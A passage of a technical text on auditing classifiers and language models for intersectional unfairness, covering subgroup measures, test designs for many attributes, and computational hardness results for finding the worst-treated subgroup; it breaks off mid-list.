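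In 2017, reporters from ProPublica, working with Consumer Reports, used this approach to audit car insurance in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They compared the prices that insurers quoted for the same safe driver in different postcodes. Some major insurers charged as much as 30% more in mostly minority postcodes than in other areas with similar accident costs. Accident costs matter here because insurers can legally charge more where claims are higher. The insurance industry disputed the findings, and the average cost of claims in an area may differ from the cost of claims by one company's customers.

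In 2022, Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin at The Markup, a US news organisation, examined more than 800,000 internet offers from four providers in 38 cities. The providers often charged the same price for very different speeds. In two-thirds of the cities with enough data for a comparison, the least white neighbourhoods got the worst offers. Older cables in some neighbourhoods could produce this pattern without anyone considering race, but residents there would still get slower internet for the same money.

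Both audits concern offers tied to an address, so the area is a sensible unit. An auditor can estimate the effect on people by weighting each area's price by its residents. Suppose insurance costs $1,200 in an area with 6,000 Black and 4,000 white drivers, and $1,000 in one with 2,000 Black and 8,000 white drivers. The average price is $1,150 for Black drivers and $1,067 for white drivers, so the gap is $200 between areas but $83 between racial groups. This method works only if everyone in an area gets the same price. If the insurer also adjusts prices for each driver's credit history or job, the auditor needs individual records to find out who pays more.

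## What a small set of attributes misses, and how to check more within the same budget

An auditor who keeps only two attributes cannot check groups defined by the others. Checking every possible pair in turn would still miss unfairness that appears only when three or more attributes are combined.

### A pattern that no two attributes reveal

Suppose a lender has the same number of applicants in each of the eight combinations of sex, age and birthplace. Its classifier accepts applicants who have either one or all three of these characteristics: being female, being over 60 and being born abroad.

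| Acceptance rate | 60 or under, born here | 60 or under, born abroad | Over 60, born here | Over 60, born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Women | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The acceptance rate for women is 50%. Among women over 60, the classifier accepts those born abroad and rejects the rest, so their rate is also 50%. The rate is the same in all 18 groups defined by one or two of the attributes, so each has a γ-unfairness of zero. But each of the eight cells has a γ-unfairness of 0.0625 (an eighth of the applicants times a 50-point gap), about three times a limit of 0.02. The linear subgroup "at least two of the three characteristics" has a γ-unfairness of 0.125, because it contains half the applicants and has an acceptance rate of 25%.

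The pattern extends to any number of attributes. With five, every group that fixes the values of four or fewer has a rate of 50%, and each cell, which fixes all five, scores 0.016. Such a classifier would pass an audit of every conjunction at a threshold of 0.02, although the linear subgroup "at least three of the five" would score 0.094.

The pattern is completely hidden only if the population is evenly divided. If 60% of applicants in every combination of sex and age were born abroad, the acceptance rate for women over 60 would be 60%, while the overall rate would stay at 50%. That group would score 0.025, and an audit of sex and age would detect the disparity. Real populations are rarely so evenly divided, so a three-attribute pattern will often affect the scores for pairs of attributes, but the effect may be too small to push any score over the limit.

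### Evidence from trained classifiers

In their 2018 empirical study, Kearns and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained to be fair on each attribute are also fair to subgroups. On four datasets, they trained one set of classifiers to limit differences in false positive rates between single-attribute groups, and another to limit γ-unfairness for linear subgroups over all the protected attributes. They then ran their heuristic auditor on both sets.

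| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup unfairness after single-attribute training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Much higher than after subgroup training |
| Law School (who passes the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | About the same |
| Adult (who earns at least $50,000) | 2,021 | 3 | Much higher |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Higher: 0.002 at best, against 0 |

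Law School is the exception, but its short list of protected attributes does not by itself explain why. Adult has an even shorter list, and single-attribute training still left a large amount of subgroup unfairness there. An auditor therefore cannot assume that single-attribute checks are enough just because there are few attributes.

The Student result is weaker than it looks, because a score of 0.002 among 396 students corresponds to less than one extra false positive. On the other three datasets, reducing single-attribute unfairness also reduced subgroup unfairness, though subgroup training reduced it more on Communities and Adult.

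Some of the remaining unfairness may involve single attributes rather than combinations. The single-attribute method split continuous attributes at their average, whereas a linear subgroup can split them elsewhere. Bad treatment of communities with an exceptionally high percentage of Black residents could therefore count as subgroup unfairness. The training methods were also imperfect. On Adult, subgroup training had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, and a few classifiers from single-attribute training slightly outperformed those from subgroup training, which the theory rules out.

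### Evidence from language models

Rahul and colleagues measured how often a language model treats a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families and one closed model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rated 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items, such as whether the person is the life of the party. Each persona had a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. To separate the effect of each attribute, the researchers assigned them independently, except that religion had to fit the caste.

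A regression then estimated the effect of every value of every attribute. Adding up the effects gave a predicted set of answers for each of 738 pairs of values, and the researchers measured how far the actual average was from the prediction. To see how large this distance could be by chance, they built 2,000 artificial datasets that kept the separate effects but cancelled any interaction. They flagged a pair only if its distance, adjusted for group size, exceeded the largest adjusted distance in 95% of those datasets. This was meant to keep the risk of any false flag among the 738 pairs at about 5%.

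In the open models, this method flagged an average of 22 pairs, while the usual test, which checks whether a combination fares worse than each of its parts, flagged 52. Only about nine pairs were in both sets, so most of what the usual test flags as intersectional bias can come from separate effects that add up. The usual test also misses real interactions, particularly when two identities shift the answers in opposite directions. In synthetic data with planted interactions, this method found 84% of them, while the usual test found 32%, even with improved significance testing.

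Some interactions survived. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation accounted for a third of the flags but under 2% of the pairs tested. The researchers confirmed this interaction in all 13 open models, using sets of four personas that differed only in two labels. In each set, one persona had neither label changed, two had one changed, and one had both changed. The same method revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main test had missed it because many of the caste and class pairs had fewer than 50 personas.

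These effects are small and partly unstable. A typical model gave queer transgender personas anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than their two labels predicted. Only about half of the flagged pairs reappeared with a fresh sample of personas, and the direction of the effects depended on the wording of the prompt. The study tested only pairs of attributes, so it would have missed a pattern like the lender's, in which each attribute and each pair looks normal on its own.

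For an auditor deciding what to cut, the study supports checking many attributes separately more than checking only a few. If the attributes' effects are mostly additive, single-attribute results predict most combinations fairly well, but only for attributes included in the audit. An auditor who left out caste would learn nothing about its effect, alone or in combination with other attributes.

Single-attribute tests still miss some failures. In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) swapped identity words in existing texts and checked whether the answers of 18 language models changed. Swapping two words at once changed the answer in 14.61% of tests. In 16.62% of those cases, neither swap alone had changed it, so testing one attribute at a time would have missed the failure. For example, GPT-3.5 judged a film review negative when the text mentioned Pakistani moviegoers or trans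 women, but positive when it mentioned both. Not all of the missed failures are true interactions, because two small shifts in the same direction can together change a yes/no answer.

### Checking many attributes, a few at a time

An auditor can keep all the attributes and limit how many are combined. The number of groups that fix exactly t out of n attributes, each with v values, is

vᵗ × C(n, t)

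which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses to count combinations in software tests. With 18 yes/no attributes, there are 2 × 18 = 36 single-attribute groups and 4 × 153 = 612 pairs, which makes 648 groups.

The table below does not count the whole population as a group, and is based on a slow program that checks a thousand groups a second. The last column gives the number of records needed to estimate every group's γ-unfairness to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, calculated with the formula from the section on data.

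| Attributes in the audit | Most attributes combined | Groups | Time | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | under a second | 7,200 |
| 18 | 2 | 648 | under a second | 12,700 |
| 18 | 3 | 7,176 | 7 seconds | 15,700 |
| 18 | 4 | 56,136 | 56 seconds | 18,300 |
| 18 | 5 | 330,312 | 5.5 minutes | 20,500 |
| 18 | 18 | 387,420,488 | 4.5 days | 29,300 |

The brute-force audit of communities checked 400 linear subgroups on two attributes. With a little more computation, it could have split each of the 18 attributes in two and checked all 648 subgroups defined by one or two of them. Including triples would have taken seven seconds per training round on the slow program, or about two and a half hours for all 1,301 rounds. However, subgroups defined this way would not have included every linear subgroup on the original two attributes, so the audit would have covered more attributes but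 lost some detail on those two.

It is harder to say how many attributes an auditor should combine. In software testing, NIST reports that one or two factors cause most failures, that progressively fewer failures involve three or more, and that none it has seen involved more than six. There is no comparable tally for unfair treatment.

The γ-unfairness limit is a better guide, since an audit with a limit of 0.02 can never flag a group that makes up 2% or less of the population. If every attribute splits the population evenly and independently, a conjunction of five attributes covers 3.1% of people and one of six covers 1.6%. Stopping at five attributes would then miss no group that the audit could have flagged, and it would cut the list from 387 million groups to 330,312.

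This reasoning fails when most people share the same value of each attribute. If 90% of people have no disability, 90% were born in the country, and so on for six independent attributes, the group with all six majority values still contains 53% of the population. An auditor should therefore use group size as well as the number of attributes to decide which deeper combinations to drop.

### Coarser categories for combinations

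Merging categories also shortens the list, and an auditor can merge them in combinations of attributes while still checking the original categories one at a time. The Californian income data from the section on counting has ten age bands, six regions of birth, two sexes and nine races, which give 2,309 groups, not counting the whole population. If the combinations use only two age bands and two birthplaces (US and abroad), they produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 − 1 = 269 groups. Checking the original age bands and regions one at a time adds at most 16, for a total of at most 285, about an eighth of the original list.

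The drawback is that opposite treatment within a merged category can cancel out. If a lender accepts 30% of Black women in their twenties and 70% of an equal number in their thirties, the rate for Black women under 40 is an unremarkable 50%. The separate checks on age will not reveal this if other applicants in their twenties and thirties are accepted at similar rates. An auditor with computing time to spare can repeat the audit with a different cut-off, such as 30 or 60, which adds far fewer groups than using all ten bands in every combination.

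### When auditors write their own test cases

Audits of language models often don't depend on existing records. The auditor can write a prompt about a disabled Muslim woman over 80 as easily as one about any other person, so small groups are no longer a problem. The limit is the number of queries the auditor can afford. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3 and GPT-4 on 4,700 cases, produced by filling 12 templates with two to four attributes each, such as religion, occupation and language. Rahul and colleagues' main audit needed 820,000 queries per model, with 82 items for each of 10,000 personas.

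Software testers cover many combinations with few tests by using t-way designs, in which every combination of values for any t attributes appears in at least one test. Each test specifies all the attributes, so it covers many combinations at once. For four yes/no attributes, five personas can cover every pair of values. One persona has none of the attributes, and each of the other four has all but one, with a different one missing each time.

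The number of tests needed grows slowly as attributes are added. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) as the largest number of yes/no attributes whose pairs N tests can cover, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests cover 15 attributes and eight cover 35, so 18 attributes need only eight personas, compared with 262,144 to list every possible one. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating how a system's fairness changes over time, uses such designs because each simulation is slow. Its example covers all pairs of ten yes/no settings with 12 runs instead of 1,024. By the formula, six would be enough, although a larger design repeats some pairs and so provides more information about each.

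According to NIST, the number of tests for larger t is roughly proportional to vᵗ × log n, where v is the number of values per attribute and n is the number of attributes. Adding attributes therefore requires few extra tests, far fewer than adding values to each attribute or raising t. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers have used t-way designs to generate varied test data for fairness.

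In the eight-persona design, some pairs of values appear only once or twice, which is enough to trigger an error that always occurs but not to estimate an acceptance rate. Auditors can repeat the design with many different templates, or use a balanced design. For example, 20 personas can cover 18 attributes with every pair of values appearing exactly five times.

Even a balanced design can miss combinations of more than t attributes. The smallest design that covers all pairs of the lender's three characteristics has four applicants: one with none of the characteristics and three with two each. Each has an even number of characteristics, so the classifier rejects all four and the auditor sees no difference between groups. A three-way design must include all eight combinations, which would reveal the pattern.

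### Searching on one half of the data and testing on the other

When auditors work with records, a longer list of attributes requires stricter statistical tests, because more tests produce more false alarms. Cherian and Candès audit a model on records that its developer did not use to train it. An auditor can split such records in half, search one half for the groups that seem worst treated, and test only those groups on the other half. The correction for multiple tests then depends on how many groups the auditor tests on the second half, not on how many the search covered.

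Suppose a group has 400 members and a rate near 50%. With a Bonferroni correction for 7,176 groups, its margin of error on the full data is ±11 percentage points. If the auditor instead splits the data in half, uses the first half to pick the five worst groups, and tests only those on the second half, the margin is ±9 points, even though only about 200 of the group's members are in that half. If the auditor tests only one group on the second half, the margin is ±7 points. For an audit of two attributes with eight groups, the full data already give ±7 points, so splitting has no advantage.

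The second half also gives a less inflated estimate of the gap. The group that looks worst among thousands in the first half usually ranks there partly by chance, and that chance error doesn't recur in the second half. However, splitting the data leaves less for the search, which may then choose the wrong candidates. If all the candidates pass in the second half, the auditor has evidence about those groups but can't certify the rest of the list.

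### Protecting every larger group through the cells

With the ratio measure that Foulds and colleagues propose, called differential fairness, a limit that holds for every cell also holds for every larger group. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and any two cells i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ (probability of the outcome in cell i) ÷ (probability of the outcome in cell j) ≤ e^ε

A value of zero means all cells have the same rates, and a value of 0.69 means no outcome is more than twice as likely in one cell as in another.

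The proof uses the fact that the rate in a larger group is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. That rate must lie between the lowest and highest cell rates, so the ratio between two larger groups' rates cannot exceed the largest ratio between cell rates. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example about university admissions, using numbers adapted from a medical study.

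| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, where admission rates are lower. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Even so, the differential fairness measure ε is higher for race and gender together than for either alone. The largest ratio between subgroups is in rejections, which are 4.5 times as likely for gender B of race 2 as for gender A of race 1, so ε is 1.51. It is 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

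With 18 yes/no attributes, the auditor must check 262,144 cells instead of 387 million groups. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the approach to other measures. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) proves a similar result for differences and ratios of acceptance rates. It also derives how much the rates should vary at each level of detail under perfect fairness, so auditors can judge whether the variation among finer groups is excessive.

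This shortcut reduces the computation needed but not the data, because it depends on the rate in every cell, however small. A single cell with no acceptances makes ε infinite. To avoid this, Foulds and colleagues add a few imaginary people with each outcome to every cell. With one of each, a cell with no acceptances among three people gets an estimated rate of 1/5, and an empty cell gets 1/2. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau object that when data are scarce, the result depends almost entirely on how many imaginary people the auditor adds. If the worst-treated group has no records, the estimate won't reflect how that group is treated.

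The shortcut doesn't work for γ-unfairness, but an auditor can get a cruder guarantee by adding up the scores of all the cells with above-average rates. No conjunction, linear subgroup or other set of cells can score higher than that total, which is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 in the lender's case. But with sparse data, chance differences between thousands of cells inflate the total, so it will rarely be low enough for a classifier to pass the audit.

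### Estimating combinations from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau ask when single-attribute results determine how unfair the combinations of attributes are. They use the same kind of ratio as differential fairness. Suppose an auditor considers only acceptances, and the attributes are independent of each other both in the population and among the people who are accepted. The auditor can then multiply the single-attribute ratios to get the ratio for the combinations.

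Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 50%, and sex, race and age each split the applicants into two equal groups with acceptance rates of 54.5% and 45.5%, a ratio of 1.2. If both conditions hold, the best-treated cell has an acceptance rate of 65% and the worst-treated cell 38%, a ratio of 1.2³ = 1.73. Each attribute alone would pass the four-fifths rule, since 45.5/54.5 = 0.83, but the worst-treated cell would fail it, because its rate is only 0.58 times that of the best-treated cell.

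The second condition is difficult because it depends on the classifier. The lender's three attributes are independent among all applicants, but among accepted applicants, any two determine the third. Multiplying the single-attribute ratios gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which would indicate perfect fairness, even though the classifier rejects everyone in half the cells. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample with two attributes, in which the single-attribute ratios are all 1 but one cell has three times the acceptance rate of another. They also acknowledge that real data almost never meet the conditions exactly. If the conditions must also hold among rejected applicants, a yes/no classifier can meet them only if at most one attribute is related to its decisions.

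For the general case, they prove a bound with an added penalty for dependence between the attributes. It covers all but a chosen share δ of random comparisons between people who got the same decision:

ε = sum of single-attribute unfairness + 2√2 × s* ÷ √δ

The single-attribute terms are logarithms of ratios, and s* measures how far the data are from meeting the two conditions. Estimating s* requires data on how the attributes occur together, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the total number of records, not on the number in each cell. The penalty grows quickly with s*. With δ = 0.1, an s* of 0.1 adds 0.89 to the bound, which multiplies the permitted ratio by 2.4.

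Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 1990 US census data, using 12 sets of eight protected attributes and a classifier that predicted poverty. They found the bounds too loose to be very effective. The sum without the penalty was reasonably close to the true unfairness on average, but it is only an estimate, so it cannot rule out that some group is treated badly.

Their most practical idea is to use s* to decide which attributes to combine. The program starts with every attribute separate. At each step, it merges the two attributes or sets of attributes whose merger gives the lowest s*, as long as every resulting combination has enough records. It stops when no further merger is possible. This improved the estimates on the census data. An auditor who can examine only some combinations in detail could use the same procedure to choose them, but it would reveal the lender's pattern only if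 it merged all three attributes.

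## Why no fast method is guaranteed to find the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no search for the worst-treated subgroup can be both fast and guaranteed to work on all data. They showed that auditing a class of groups is equivalent to a learning problem that computer scientists already had strong reasons to think is hard. An auditor who doesn't shorten the list of subgroups therefore can't count on a shortcut like the one a navigation program uses to find the shortest route without trying every road.

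### Unfair treatment makes decisions easier to predict

If a lender treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps predict the lender's decisions. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of all applicants, but 70% of a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The group's γ-unfairness is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Now suppose someone guesses "accepted" for every member of the group and "rejected" for everyone else. The table shows the result for 1,000 applicants.

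| | Accepted | Rejected | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group (100) | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Outside the group (900) | 430 | 470 | 470 |
| All applicants (1,000) | 500 | 500 | 540 |

The guesses are right 54% of the time, 4 points better than a coin flip. This gain is twice the γ-unfairness because the group has 20 more acceptances than the overall rate would give it, so everyone else has 20 fewer, and each difference adds 20 correct guesses.

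Hsu and colleagues prove an exact formula for any group and any acceptance rate. At a rate of 50%, it becomes

share of correct guesses = 50% + 2 × γ-unfairness

If the group is accepted less often than average, the formula applies to the opposite guess, "rejected if in the group, accepted if not". The original proof by Kearns and colleagues uses a looser bound, which guarantees only 52% in this example.

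### The proof in both directions

Agnostic learning means finding the rule in a given class that best fits a set of labelled examples, even if no rule in the class fits them perfectly. Weak agnostic learning requires only that, if some rule in the class beats a coin flip by a certain margin, the algorithm returns a rule that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by a smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues allow an auditor the same leeway, so if some group exceeds the limit γ, the auditor need only return a group that exceeds a somewhat lower limit.

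An auditor who has a weak agnostic learner can use it to audit a lender that accepts half its applicants:

1. The auditor gives the learner each applicant's protected attributes and, as the label to predict, the lender's decision.
2. If some group has a γ-unfairness of 0.02, a rule based on membership in that group is right 54% of the time. The class therefore contains a rule that beats a coin flip.
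3. The learner returns a rule that may be slightly worse, such as one that is right 53% of the time.
4. The people whom this rule predicts to be accepted form a group with a γ-unfairness of 0.015, because 53% = 50% + 2 × 0.015. That group is a certificate for any limit below 0.015.

The same steps work in reverse. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients have a disease from a list of symptoms, and half of its patients have it. The hospital has no learning algorithm, but it does have a fast auditor:

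1. The hospital relabels its data, so that symptoms become "protected attributes" and having the disease becomes "accepted".
2. If some rule predicts the disease correctly 54% of the time, the patients it picks out form a group with a γ-unfairness of 0.02.
3. The auditor returns a group with a γ-unfairness of, say, 0.015.
4. The hospital predicts the disease from membership in that group and is right 53% of the time.

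Anyone can turn a learning problem into an audit in this way, so a fast auditing method that worked on all data would also be a fast learning method for all data.

The proof assumes that if the class contains a group, it also contains the group made up of everyone else. Conjunctions don't meet this condition, since no single conjunction describes everyone who is not a Black woman. Kearns and colleagues point out that swapping the labels avoids this problem. They also extend the proof to false positive rates by applying it only to people whose true label is negative.

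### Acceptance rates other than 50%

At other acceptance rates, an auditor who looks for the most accurate rule can miss an unfairly treated group. Suppose a lender accepts 90% of all applicants, but only 70% of a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The γ-unfairness is again 0.02. A learner that maximises accuracy would ignore the group, because guessing "accepted" for everyone is right 90% of the time, while guessing "rejected" for the group and "accepted" for everyone else is right 86% of the time.

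One solution is to give rejected applicants more weight, so that acceptances and rejections each count for half the total. Guessing "accepted" for everyone then scores 50%, while guessing based on the group scores 61%.

Hsu and colleagues instead compare only groups of the same size. For a group of 10% that the lender treats like everyone else, the same kind of guess would be right 82% of the time. The mistreated group's 86% is 4 percentage points higher, which is again twice its γ-unfairness. The auditor repeats the search at a series of group sizes. For example, testing sizes from 5% to 50% of the population in steps of 0.1 percentage points adds an error of at most 0.002 to the highest score. This method leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so an auditor can use learning algorithms that work only for particular distributions.

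### What the theorem rules out

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the running time grows with the cube of the number of attributes, doubling the number of attributes from 18 to 36 multiplies it by 8. Checking every conjunction takes longer than polynomial time, because the same doubling multiplies the number of conjunctions by 387 million.

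Kearns and colleagues conclude that for both conjunctions and linear subgroups, there are data on which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem. This conclusion rests on assumptions they describe only as "standard". For these two classes, the usual assumption is P ≠ NP, where P is the set of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time and NP is the set whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In auditing, for example, checking a certificate takes one calculation, but finding one may take a long search. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

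Vitaly Feldman and three co-authors had shown in 2009 that the learning problem is hard even when some conjunction predicts 99% of the labels correctly. Finding any conjunction or linear rule that is right 51% of the time is still NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. By the formula above, 99% accuracy corresponds to a γ-unfairness of 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25, and 51% accuracy corresponds to 0.005. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no fast method without random choices can guarantee finding even a slightly unfair group when an extremely unfair one exists. For methods that make random choices, this conclusion needs a slightly stronger assumption. Davidson and Ravi's search for the simplest unfairly treated group is also intractable.

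A related but stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that the time needed to solve a family of logic puzzles called satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 by finding a subexponential algorithm. This leaves P ≠ NP open, because a subexponential running time can still grow faster than any polynomial. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, notes that the refutation removes the basis for every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis. But he also calculates that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it will not speed up any real audit.

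### A guarantee for Gaussian data

The theorem concerns the worst possible data, so Hsu and colleagues studied whether auditing is easier on well-behaved data. They assumed that the attributes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that they are independent and each follows a bell curve centered at zero.

For linear subgroups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, they found a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method that runs in polynomial time for any fixed error ε the auditor chooses. It applies an existing learning algorithm twice, once to the real decisions and once to the reversed decisions, and keeps the group with the larger gap. That gap is very likely to be within 2ε of the largest one. Each of these groups contains half the population, so the γ-unfairness is then within ε of the maximum.

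Hsu and colleagues describe this as the first such scheme for a nontrivial class of combined subgroups, but it needs far too many records to be practical. The number required is the number of attributes raised to a power that grows as the error ε shrinks. Even if that power were only 1/ε, auditing 18 attributes with an error of 0.01 would require 18¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁵, records.

Like the brute-force audit of communities, the learning algorithm cannot single out a small, badly treated group. Its guarantee also covers few real audits, because many protected attributes, such as sex and race, don't follow a bell curve. However, Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods for testing whether a dataset has the properties the algorithm relies on. If the data pass these tests and the audit finds no significantly harmed group, the auditor can certify that the classifier is fair to this class of groups.

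### Why other boundaries make the problem hard

If the boundary can be anywhere, auditing is hard even with Gaussian data. To prove this, Hsu and colleagues compare two kinds of dataset. In one, the decisions are coin flips, so every group gets the same treatment. In the other, each person's decision depends on a total computed with hidden weights. The range of totals is divided into many narrow stripes that alternate between acceptance and rejection, with a little noise. Under a cryptographic assumption explained below, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two kinds apart.

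The striped data always contain an unfairly treated linear subgroup. Suppose each stripe is 0.3 standard deviations wide, with an acceptance stripe from 0 to 0.3, and ignore the noise. Let one group be everyone with a total above 0.1, and the other be everyone with a total below 0.2. The 4% of people between 0.1 and 0.2 belong to both groups, and the classifier accepts all of them. Everyone else belongs to exactly one group. The two groups' surpluses of acceptances therefore add up to the surplus of the whole population, which is zero, plus the surplus of the 4%, which is 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02. So at least one of the groups must have a γ-unfairness of about 0.01 or more.

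An auditor who could reliably find such a group could also distinguish stripes from coin flips. Therefore, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding a group with even a small fraction of the worst group's unfairness, such as 1/d or 1/d², where d is the number of attributes. The same limit applies even if the auditor only has to say whether a harmed group exists, because a correct answer would still reveal which kind of dataset it is.

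In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) extend the result to boundaries through the centre. They use the same stripes but show that the group with a total above zero is itself treated unfairly. On that side of the centre, each acceptance stripe contains more people than the rejection stripe after it, because it is closer to the middle of the bell curve. With the stripes described above, the group's acceptance rate is 56%, and its γ-unfairness is 0.03.

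That group is hard to find because a boundary that is nearly right shows almost as little unfairness as one that is completely wrong. If the boundary is 20 degrees away from the right direction, the γ-unfairness drops from 0.03 to about 0.00004, because each side then contains almost equal numbers of accepted and rejected people. With 18 attributes, fewer than one in 100 million random directions would fall within 20 degrees of the right one.

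This result is compatible with the approximation scheme, which covers the same groups, because the scheme allows a fixed error. In the hard datasets, the stripes get narrower as the number of attributes grows, so the hidden unfairness eventually falls below any fixed ε and the scheme is allowed to miss it. Huang and Juba prove that no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee an error that shrinks like 1/(log d)^0.51, or like the same expression with any other power above one half. Even that error would only roughly halve if the number of attributes grew from 18 to 18,000.

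### The Learning With Errors assumption

The hardness results for Gaussian data depend on a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE), which is also a basis for modern cryptography. An LWE problem hides a list of secret numbers behind slightly wrong equations. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and the arithmetic wraps around at 17, like the hours on a clock. For the random pair (4, 6), the exact answer is 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42, which wraps around to 8. The solver sees the pair and an answer with a small error, such as 9.

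School algebra would reveal the secret numbers from a few equations if the answers had no errors, but each step of the algebra makes the errors larger. When there are hundreds of secret numbers, the errors grow too large for this method to recover them. In the version that the audit theorems use, the solver only has to tell the answers with errors from random numbers. The secret numbers correspond to the hidden weights in the striped data, and the wrapping produces the stripes.

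Hsu and colleagues assume that no algorithm can solve LWE with d secret numbers in time 2^(d^α), for any α below 1. Huang and Juba, who use the same kind of assumption, explain why researchers find it plausible. A fast method for LWE would also give a fast method for estimating the shortest distance between points in a lattice, which is a regular grid in many dimensions. Every known method for that problem takes exponential time.

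In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for versions of LWE that use structured lattices. These lattices have special algebraic properties that generic lattices lack and that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that two structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

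The audit theorems are unaffected because they use the unstructured version, in which the numbers in each equation are independent of those in the other equations. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or otherwise, on mainstream unstructured systems. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for the security of these systems.

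Two other papers from autumn 2026 do concern unstructured LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) and *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) give algorithms that solve it in roughly 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, where n is the number of secret numbers. This is only slightly faster than exponential, because ln ln n is still below 4 when n is 10²⁰. To refute the assumption, an algorithm's exponent would have to grow no faster than a power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms also need smaller errors than the assumption specifies. If the number at which the arithmetic wraps around is a fixed power of n, the errors must grow more slowly than any power of n, but those in the assumption grow with √n.

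Researchers have announced more serious attacks, but these failed. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) describes a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE from April 2024. Its author withdrew the claim that month after two researchers independently found a bug. Another claimed quantum attack, in August 2026, would also have applied to LWE. fprox later added the answer "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted the assumption for unstructured LWE.

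### What remains possible

These theorems all describe what happens as the number of attributes grows without limit. A program can still check every conjunction of 18 yes/no attributes in minutes. If the number of attributes is fixed, even listing all the linear subgroups takes time polynomial in the number of records, but with more than a few attributes the exponent is too large for this to be practical.

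Real data may also be much easier than the worst case. A lender with the striped pattern would accept an applicant with a total of 0.29, reject one with 0.31 and accept one with 0.61. Most real classifiers probably treat similar people more consistently than that. A group that overlaps heavily with the worst-treated one would then also look unfair, which would help a search get closer to the worst-treated group.

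Under the LWE assumption, the problem is hard for striped datasets whose hidden weights are chosen at random, whereas NP-hardness only implies that some hard cases exist. In principle, an organisation could therefore choose random weights and deliberately build a classifier whose unfairness no fast auditor could reliably detect.

It also remains unclear how hard it is to audit conjunctions on well-behaved data. The hard cases for Gaussian data involve linear subgroups. Hsu and colleagues leave conjunctions for future work and suggest that a better guarantee might be possible for them because they are simple.

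The equivalence is also useful in practice because it holds for each dataset separately. Kearns and colleagues point out that standard learning methods often work well on real data even when the problem is hard in theory, and any method that learns to predict a classifier's decisions from protected attributes can also audit that classifier.

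## Searching many attributes without listing every subgroup

When there are too many subgroups to list, an auditor can use a heuristic search, which is fast but may miss the worst group. Pruned enumeration and exact solvers should find that group if they run to the end. This can take a very long time, but on real data they often finish quickly despite the hardness theorems. If any of these methods finds an unfair subgroup, anyone can verify it with one calculation. Finding none is weaker evidence of fairness after a heuristic search, because the search may have missed one.

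### Reading a subgroup off a regression

The heuristic auditor of Kearns and colleagues uses linear regression, a standard way to predict a number from a weighted sum of attributes. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of applicants. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Give every rejected applicant a score of +0.6 and every accepted applicant −0.4, so that the scores average zero.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this score from the protected attributes alone.
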